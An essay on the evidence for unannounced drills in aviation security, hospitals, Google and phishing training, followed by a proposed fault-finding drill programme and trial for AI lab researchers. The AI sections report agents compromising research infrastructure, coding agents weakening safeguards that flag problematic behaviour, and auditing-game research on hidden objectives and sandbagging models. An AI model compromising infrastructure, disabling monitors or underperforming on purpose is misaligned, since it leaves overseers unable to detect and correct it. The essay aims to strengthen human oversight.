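In an unannounced drill, people have to notice the fault themselves while they do their ordinary work. Such drills measure readiness fairly well and are good at exposing practical obstacles such as a missing key or an absent manager. There is much less evidence that they improve people's skills. In the largest randomised trial, teaching people straight after they failed a drill helped very little.

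### Measuring readiness and building skill

Measuring readiness requires realistic faults, no warning, and enough attempts to tell skill from luck. To build skill, people need frequent chances to try again after being told what they missed. A hospital that simulates one cardiac arrest a year learns something about its response but gives each nurse almost no practice.

In an announced drill, people don't have to notice the fault or decide whether it is real. Suppose a warning light comes on by mistake in one shift in 100 and because of a real fault in one shift in 10,000. On an ordinary day, a lit warning is real only about 1% of the time, and acting on it may mean stopping work for nothing. When a drill is announced, everyone knows the light is part of the exercise, so no one worries about stopping work needlessly. A crew that reacts at once in the drill might therefore wait on an ordinary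 day. Announced drills can still show whether people know the procedure and have the right equipment.

### How the drills run

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, a method called threat image projection. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the rules for this. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared announced and unannounced emergencies staged in a working emergency department in Quebec. Google's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes how the company causes failures in its own services every year. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent its staff simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results as a randomised trial in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

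| | Airport X-rays | Hospital emergencies | Google's disaster tests | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | the system's administrator; screeners know that fakes appear, but not when | the research team | the technical team that designs the tests and the coordinators who schedule them | IT security staff; employees know that tests happen, but not when |
| What the organisers inject | an image of a gun, knife or bomb | a manikin with a severe injury or cardiac arrest | outages of data centres, networks and offices; the absence of key people | an email with a link like those attackers send |
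| How it stops | a message reveals the fake once the screener responds or runs out of time | the team cancels if conditions are unsafe; sessions last 30 minutes | a command centre reverses the test, following a plan written beforehand | the link opens only a lesson or an error page |
| What they record | each screener's hits and misses, for at least 12 months | safety hazards, waiting times, patients who leave untreated | problems to fix | clicks, time spent on the lesson and whether people finished it |

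In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers describe a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines that run the company's live service. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers are there to respond.

Drills are often hard to keep secret. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has people try to carry prohibited items through its airport checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local officials had been running them. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local ones. At one small airport, managers struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. In another phishing study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025),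 the researchers split employees into 30 random groups and varied when they sent the emails so that colleagues would be less likely to warn one another.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Real bombs and guns hardly ever pass through an airport X-ray machine, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Threat image projection typically adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, so screeners see threats regularly and learn at once whether they were right.

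Threat image projection also measures screeners' performance fairly well. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not in another. Buser's team needed about 100 fakes per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

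Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 fakes by the formula they used. The airport's screeners saw about 1,650 each on average, so most would need several months to reach 170. TSA sends screeners for remedial training based on one month's results. If American screeners see fakes at a similar rate, some of them are probably sent because of bad luck.

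The fakes also have to be hard enough to measure individual screeners reliably. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin baggage screeners who found almost all the fakes. Even after seven months, their scores on odd days were only weakly related to their scores on even days (r = .33). With a harder set of images, 74 hold baggage screeners had much more consistent scores after just one month (r = .70). False alarm rates among the cabin screeners ranged from 0% to 19%. Screeners who flag more bags will find more fakes, so a score based only on hits favors those who raise more false alarms.

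Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with fake weapons inserted, from an airport where screeners found 88% of the fakes. The raters judged about a third of the images unrealistic, either because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because no attacker would have put it there. This included 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. If screeners sometimes recognise a fake because it looks fake, the 88% detection rate overstates how many real weapons they would find. Screeners may also be learning to look for the wrong signs.

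None of these studies compared screeners who worked with threat image projection to screeners who worked without it, so they provide little evidence that it builds skill. Seeing more threats may help only while the fake ones keep appearing. Software problems turned the system off for long periods at some airports, and TSA could have tested this by comparing covert test results there before and during the gap, but its records were poor. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in 2013. GAO has since recorded its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

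### Lessons for people who fail

Ho and colleagues had much stronger evidence on teaching. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a lesson, either a page of text or an interactive exercise. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

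Employees in the four training groups were 1.7 percentage points less likely to click on an email than those in the control group. The effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation that happened to send its harder emails first would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Clicking was not significantly linked to how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course.

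More than half the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than others offered one. But they had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a text lesson did no better than those who abandoned it.

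Other trials also found little or no benefit. Lain and colleagues' *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports on a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, half of whom were sent to a training page if they clicked. That half went on to click more often than the other half, 3,593 times compared with 3,087. Some of them never saw the page, so the page can't have caused all of the difference. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain's group found a small benefit but attributed it to the reminder that phishing exists, because employees rarely read the lesson. The group concluded that phishing is more a problem of attention than of knowledge.

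These trials don't show what the drills themselves achieve. Ho's control group received the same fake emails as everyone else, so the trial measured only the value of the lesson. The trial is also weak evidence about people whose main job is to watch for faults. A nurse who gets eight fake emails in a year is busy with other work, while the airport screeners saw hundreds of fakes a year and got immediate feedback on each.

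### Missing keys and absent managers

Drills are best at finding obstacles that would otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. Google once simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by shutting down a data centre and cutting off the headquarters. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but those were at headquarters, so the moves failed. The data centre shutdown also broke the systems that check people's identity, so most teams couldn't log in to their computers. A system for approving internal requests kept working, but all the important approvers were at headquarters, and only they could name substitutes.

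Google had a written plan for communicating in an emergency. In the first drill, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. In another drill, a data centre on backup power needed a large amount of diesel. Nobody there knew where to find the procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

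Drills in hospitals reveal similar problems. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes 74 unannounced drills at a city hospital, in which staff believed they were responding to a real arrest. The drills exposed 106 different hazards involving equipment, medicines, staffing and technique. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, found almost one system error per drill and judged that most of these delayed or otherwise harmed treatment.

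The number of hazards found depends heavily on how hard the observers look. *Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department*, a study from a teaching hospital in Nepal, reports that its team found more than ten hazards per simulation, while an American emergency department found one for every 1.2 simulations. Hospitals can use such counts to decide what to fix, but not to judge which hospital is safer.

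Drills may not need to be unannounced to reveal hazards. In the Quebec study, 13 announced sessions revealed 14 hazards and five unannounced ones revealed five. Five sessions are too few to rule out a twofold difference, but it makes sense that a drill would reveal a missing drug whether or not it was announced. A hospital that mainly wants to check its equipment could therefore announce its drills, and use unannounced ones to test how staff notice and respond to an emergency.

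Some evidence suggests that staged emergencies improve the care of real patients. The Nepalese paper describes a 2012 study by Miller and colleagues, who rated teamwork during real trauma care before and after a series of simulations. Twelve of 14 aspects of teamwork improved, but only the improvement in communication was statistically significant. With 14 tests, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result if nothing had changed. Twelve improvements out of 14 would be surprising if the ratings were independent, but ratings of the same teams tend to rise and fall together. The study also had no comparison hospital.

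Finding a problem through a drill is useful only if somebody fixes it. Defense Daily, reporting on a later GAO audit, said that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to a process set up in 2015 to deal with them. By September 2018, none had been formally resolved. Chaos Monkey has had a clearer effect, as Netflix says its engineers now design all their services to survive the loss of a machine. Engineers no longer have to step in for that kind of failure, but they probably get less practice at diagnosing failures.

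### What drills cost

Drills can do damage. Google's have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. In Quebec, an average of 8.4 patients left without seeing a doctor in the six hours after an unannounced session, compared with 4.3 after an announced one. The drills may not have caused the difference, because the unannounced sessions started later in the morning, when more patients were arriving. The department also cancelled four of its nine planned unannounced sessions because it was short of nurses or exhausted nurses refused to take part. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which made these problems worse. Staff said they preferred announced sessions and found the drills stressful.

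The precautions that make drills safer also make them less informative. A hospital that cancels drills when it is short-staffed never tests how it would cope on those days. Chaos Monkey runs only during working hours, so it doesn't test what happens at night. Google exempts services that it already knows would fail, which is sensible because it still counts them as failures.

Staff may also dismiss a real emergency as a drill. None of these studies measured how often this happens, but the risk depends on how common drills are relative to real emergencies. If a hospital has 50 real cardiac arrests and five drills a year, 91% of the calls are real. If a plant has a drill every month and a serious accident once in ten years, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and an experienced operator could reasonably assume that any alarm was a drill.

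Threat image projection largely avoids this problem, although nearly every weapon that a screener sees is fake. Screeners press the same button whether or not they think the weapon is real, and the system immediately shows them if it was fake. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. Other organisations could also give staff no reason to guess whether an alarm is real, by making the first response quick and easy and having someone who can confirm within a minute or so whether it was a drill.

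### Faults that nobody chose

Someone has to choose the fault for every drill. Chaos Monkey picks machines at random, but it always causes the same fault. An airport's library contains only the weapons its compilers thought of, so a screener who finds them all may still miss a new kind of bomb.

A planned fault can have consequences the organisers did not foresee. In one Google drill, the organisers planned the loss of a data centre, but many people were surprised to find themselves locked out of their workstations. A drill can prepare an organisation for some unanticipated failures, because people need to reach each other, get access to systems and find someone with authority whatever has gone wrong. How well people notice and diagnose a fault depends much more on what the fault is, so a drill with one fault is weaker evidence that they would notice a different one.

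Google's experience also suggests that drills miss a lot. Its engineers had been running them since 2006, according to the O'Reilly book chapter *Google DiRT*. Yet after Hurricane Sandy hit the US east coast in 2012, the programme's leader told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

Asking outsiders to choose the faults would help, since they don't share all the assumptions of the people who run the system. After each real failure, organisations could also record whether any earlier drill had included the same fault, and whether the drills had exposed the obstacles that slowed people down. If most real failures are of kinds that no drill had included, good drill results are a poor guide to how people will cope with the next failure.

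## What practice could an AI lab adopt, and how would it know that it worked?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, but they would also need to know whether their researchers could cope if the AI got something wrong. A lab could build a training programme from the better parts of what pilots, plant operators and airport screeners do, taking about 6% of researchers' time. A trial with about 80 people could show whether it works, but only if the effect is large. Practice would be most valuable for noticing failures and deciding when to stop, because a lab, unlike a flight crew, can usually pause and take its time over the rest of the response.

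### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and how the lab divides its computing power. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while people supervise.

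According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development led by Claude had risen to 26% from under 1% in February. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them by type. Claude then studied how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Because the 26% figure depends on Claude models assessing Claude's role, an outside check would be useful.

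OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. Success also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs, where the agent failed or needed a person in about one task in five.

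People still step in often, which gives them some practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has been falling for a year. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that better automation leaves people with less practice for the cases that remain.

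Researchers are also losing some of their human backup. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over much of this work, and one team stopped holding office hours. That is sensible under normal conditions, but if the agents were unavailable or under suspicion, both the researchers and the colleagues they used to ask would have less troubleshooting experience to draw on.

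### What people would have to do without it

Suppose a new model scores 83% on a mathematics test, and the previous model scored 71%. The reason is that some of the test questions have leaked into the new model's training data. An agent assembled the data, ran the test and wrote a favourable report. A researcher would have to do four things:

1. **Notice that something is wrong.** No alarm goes off for good news, so the researcher has to find a 12-point rise suspicious.
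2. **Find the cause.** The model might really be better, or the fault might lie in the data, the scoring program or the older model's result.
3. **Decide whether to stop.** Colleagues may already be building on the result, and a large training run may depend on it.
4. **Redo the work.** Someone has to remove the leaked questions, write new ones and score both models again, possibly without the agent that made the mistake.

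The last two steps are easier for a lab than for a pilot. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it uses for training, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Stopping one line of work doesn't have to leave a lab's computers idle. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, the computing power used for their training runs fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of what was freed.

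A lab that can pause for two weeks has time to relearn some forgotten skills. But it can only pause if somebody notices the problem, and people see very little of what agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to Reuters. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. Because software chooses which records they see, the reviewers will miss any kind of failure it overlooks, however skilled they are.

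### What labs already do

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. The most common daily uses were debugging (55% of respondents) and having Claude explain existing code (42%). People learn how a system behaves by doing these tasks. One engineer explained that someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads a lot that doesn't help solve it, but is "building a model of how the system works" in the process.

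Some staff worried that using Claude might erode the coding skills they need to supervise it, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Others were not worried, including one who said their skills were definitely declining but that they no longer needed them.

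These are opinions, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. The answers were not anonymous, the company interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and the best models at the time were much weaker than today's. The interviews are still good evidence that some experienced engineers notice that they are practicing less, though this does not necessarily mean they have lost skill.

Some engineers deliberately solve a few problems without Claude even when they know it would succeed. One said, "It helps me keep myself sharp." This seems to be a personal habit. The steps Anthropic announced at the end of the study included supporting professional development and establishing good practice for work with AI, but not regular unaided work. OpenAI's September post describes its new safeguards in some detail and does not mention drills for staff. Either lab may have unpublished drills or rules about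 working without AI. Comparing engineers who practise with those who don't would not show whether the habit works, because those who choose to practise may already be more careful. The studies of pilots who chose to fly by hand have the same problem.

The closest thing to a fault-finding exercise in AI research is an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train models. Four teams who did not know this investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, and three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing itself and examined its internal workings. The team that failed did not have access to the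 training data or the model's internals. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab should check whether its staff have access to the material they would need, as well as whether they know how to search it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which only some of the models underperformed on purpose, so the auditors first had to decide whether there was anything to find. They could not reliably tell these models from the normal ones. Practice alone probably wouldn't fix that, since the auditors also lacked a method that worked.

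Both games show that researchers can plant a realistic fault in a model and score whether people find it. The main purpose of both games was to test auditing methods, and neither compared trained people with untrained ones months later, so they leave open whether playing such games maintains people's skills.

### A proposed programme

What follows is a proposal. The evidence for each part comes mostly from other fields, and the combination is untested.

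A lab could have its researchers work without AI for half a day every two weeks. They should use real tasks, so the time is productive, and choose debugging and interpreting results over routine coding. The pilots Casner studied kept most of their hand-flying skill but had trouble working out where they were and which instrument was wrong. In the coding trial at Anthropic, the gap between people with and without AI was widest on debugging. The lab would have to protect the time, because researchers under pressure would probably give it up first. Somebody would also have to correct the work. In Volz's study, even students who always calculated by hand got worse when they received no feedback. AI could help by reviewing each diagnosis after the researcher has written it down.

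A coordinator would also keep a hidden pool of seeded faults, perhaps 60 to begin with, and retire each one after a few people had met it. The faults would vary in type, place and severity. Pilots who practised with varied failures coped much better with a new combination than those who repeated the same exercises, although the benefit did not clearly extend to an unrelated fault. Recent events at OpenAI suggest some candidates:

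- A sign error in a derivation that later results depend on. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October after an error of this kind undermined one argument and the work that relied on it.
- A monitor that has stopped reporting. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.
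- Test questions in the training data, as in the example above.

An AI agent may repair a bug planted in shared code before any person sees it, a problem airlines don't have. The coordinator should therefore put most faults into the work agents hand over, such as reports, charts or claimed results. This is also closer to the failure that matters, a researcher accepting wrong work from an agent. To avoid contaminating real research, the coordinator would have to use a copy of the project or reveal each fault within hours, and keep a complete list of planted faults so that all of them are removed.

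During the half-days, researchers would practise some diagnoses by asking for one piece of evidence at a time, as in the withheld-information method. In the mathematics example, a search could go like this:

| Evidence the researcher asks for | Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Old model 71%, new model 83% | Real progress, leaked questions, a scoring error or a bad run of the old model |
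| The old model's score, rerun with the new settings and scoring program | 71% | The old run and the scoring program are probably fine |
| Both models' scores on newly written questions of the same difficulty | Old model 70%, new model 71% | The new model had seen the old questions |

Two well-chosen requests narrow four explanations down to one, but the first check would miss a scoring error that affects only the new model's style of answer, so a careful researcher would also read some of the marked answers. When people get stuck, the instructor should give hints first and the solution later. Van Leeuwen's pilots diagnosed 74% of failures after training with hints, compared with about half after exploring alone or hearing the answer first.

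Once a month, the lab would insert a fault into ordinary work without warning. Everyone would know that this happens, but not when. This is the only part of the programme that requires people to notice a fault they are not looking for, which is where six of the 11 nuclear crews went wrong. People should be able to flag a suspected fault with little effort, for example by pressing a button that tells the coordinator "this looks wrong" and getting an answer within a minute or so. Some reports should contain a surprising but true result, because a researcher who doubts everything would catch every fault but be of little use.

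The lab should not use the results in performance reviews. By the airport researchers' formula, it takes about 170 fake weapons to score one screener reliably enough for decisions about that person. A researcher who met one unannounced fault a month would need 14 years to meet that many. Each research fault gives more information than an X-ray image, so fewer may be enough, but one researcher's results for a year would still mostly reflect luck. Scores for a whole department would be much more reliable. Researchers who expected a bad review would also have a reason to avoid the exercises, as some airline pilots avoid hand-flying for fear that their deviations will show up in the data.

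The last part is a test, about three months after practice stops, on faults that nobody in the programme has seen. Without this test, the lab would know only that people had become good at the exercises.

### A trial with 40 people in each group

The lab could randomly assign researchers to the programme or to a comparison group. The comparison group should spend the same number of hours on something the lab might otherwise have chosen, such as reading and discussing accounts of past failures. Both groups would keep using agents for their normal work. After six months of practice and three months without it, everyone would face an unfamiliar fault during their work, without warning. Graders who did not know who had trained would decide whether each person had found the cause.

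The number of people depends on how large an effect the lab wants to be able to detect. Suppose that 40% of the comparison group would find the cause, and the lab hopes the programme raises this to 70%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The usual approximation is:

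people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.4)²

= 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 39.2, so 40 people.

The middle bracket measures how much the two groups' results would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Correct diagnoses in the comparison group | With the programme | People needed in each group |
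|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 40 |
| 51% | 74% | 66 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 40% | 55% | 170 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |

The second row uses the difference between Van Leeuwen's pilots who trained with hints and those who explored alone. That difference is probably optimistic for a lab, because those pilots took their test straight after training and could expect failures. A 30-point gain after three months would be a very good result. A trial of 80 people could easily miss a smaller gain that was still worth having, so a null result would not prove the programme useless.

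Some people will also leave or change jobs. Eight of the 25 people in Sauer's experiment did not come back after eight months. At the same rate of loss, the lab would need to start with 59 people per group to finish with 40. The estimate would still be rough. If 16 of 40 people in one group and 28 of 40 in the other found the cause, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 9 to 51 percentage points.

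If each person faced four faults, and success on one fault were moderately correlated (0.3) with success on another, the trial would need only about 19 people per group. But four faults are a small sample of what can go wrong, and one that happened to resemble the exercises could produce most of the gain. The coordinator should draw each person's four faults at random from a larger set of new ones, and report results separately for faults that resemble the exercises and faults that don't.

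Teammates may warn one another or share what they have learned, so the lab could assign whole teams instead of individuals, though this would require a larger trial. With one fault per person, teams of five and a modest tendency for teammates to score alike (a correlation of 0.1), the lab would need about 55 people, or 11 teams, in each group.

The lab should decide before the trial what would count as a correct diagnosis and which result matters most. It should also record how long people took to notice the fault, whether they stopped the work it affected, and how often they reported a fault that wasn't there. A programme that raised correct diagnoses from 40% to 70% but doubled false alarms might not be worthwhile.

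An outside evaluator could choose the test faults and publish the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The percentage of researchers who found a planted fault would reveal little about how to build a model. A lab could agree in advance to let the evaluator publish that figure, whatever it was.

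### What the programme would cost

Four hours in every 80 is 5% of a researcher's working time, and an hour a month for unannounced faults adds a little over half a percent. The loss of output might be smaller. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI. If so, four unaided hours produce as much as one hour with the model, and the lab loses three hours' output in every 80, or just under 4%. Anthropic thinks the true advantage was somewhat smaller than respondents estimated, which would reduce the loss, but models have improved since March, which would increase it.

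That loss is modest compared with the gains from AI. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's performance on clearly defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the programme slowed everything by 5%, that figure would fall to about 1.8.

Researchers may still resist spending an afternoon without agents. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A lab in a close race may also cancel these afternoons in the weeks before a release, when a wrong result could do a lot of harm.

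A smaller version would cover only the people who can stop a training run, approve a release or review flagged agent work. It would protect the most important decisions, but the person who first sees a strange result may be more junior. A reasonable compromise would be monthly unannounced faults for everyone and half-days for a smaller group.

### If AI is the better troubleshooter

Practice is harder to justify if AI finds faults better than trained people do. Anthropic describes a case in which tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash after an ordinary software update. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says a person would have needed two to three days.

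The company also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. This is not a fair comparison between the two, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong and the judge was another Claude. But the result is a clear improvement on the 51% scored by the best model five months earlier.

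The objection holds for faults like the crash. Anyone can check whether the repair worked by seeing whether the jobs run, so a lab gains little from having people find such faults slowly by hand. Bainbridge similarly preferred automatic shutdown to a trained operator for plants that are easy to stop.

The case for having AI investigate failures is weaker when the failure is in the AI's own work or in the software that monitors it. An agent that misread its instructions may misread them again when it investigates. A lab should probably ask a different company's model, although models trained on similar data may miss some of the same problems. Anthropic calculated that an automated Claude review would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable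 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the research organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

In the trial, the coordinator could give the same test faults to agents working alone, trained people working alone, and trained people working with agents. In some cases the agent should offer a plausible but wrong explanation, since a supervisor has to be able to reject one. If trained people added nothing to what agents found alone, even in these cases, the lab should spend the money on better automated checks. It should repeat the comparison whenever it adopts a much stronger model, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

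### Skills that go out of date

One engineer at Anthropic argued that worrying about getting rusty assumes that coding will return to what it was before capable AI, which the engineer doubted. Another said that "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Both points have some merit. People usually relearn a skill in fewer than half the attempts it first took, and a lab that can pause has time for some relearning. Practising the details of a software tool that the lab will replace next year is mostly a waste.

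General ways of checking a result probably stay useful when the software changes. A researcher can still rerun an old case whose result should not have changed, or try the model on new questions. Shepherd's trainees did best on new faults when they had learned such general rules. The lab should therefore practise these checks on its current systems, and the coordinator should replace faults that no longer make sense.

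The argument about relearning also assumes that people once had the skill. A senior engineer told Anthropic that they knew what a good answer looked like because they had learned to write software "the hard way". New staff who have always worked with agents may never have learned that way, and they would need longer and more closely supervised practice than a half-day every two weeks. The trial should include enough of them to show whether the programme works for beginners as well as for people who were already skilled.

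### Faults that somebody thought of

As with any drill, the programme can only plant faults that someone has foreseen. A pool of 60 faults is limited to what the coordinator can imagine, and an AI system that generates faults would add only those it can produce.

The lab can at least check whether the pool of faults has become too familiar. It could have outsiders, such as an evaluator or researchers from another company, write 12 of the 60 faults and keep them hidden from the coordinator's team until they are used. If the lab's researchers did much worse on those 12 than on faults of similar difficulty written by their colleagues, that would suggest they had been learning how their colleagues think.
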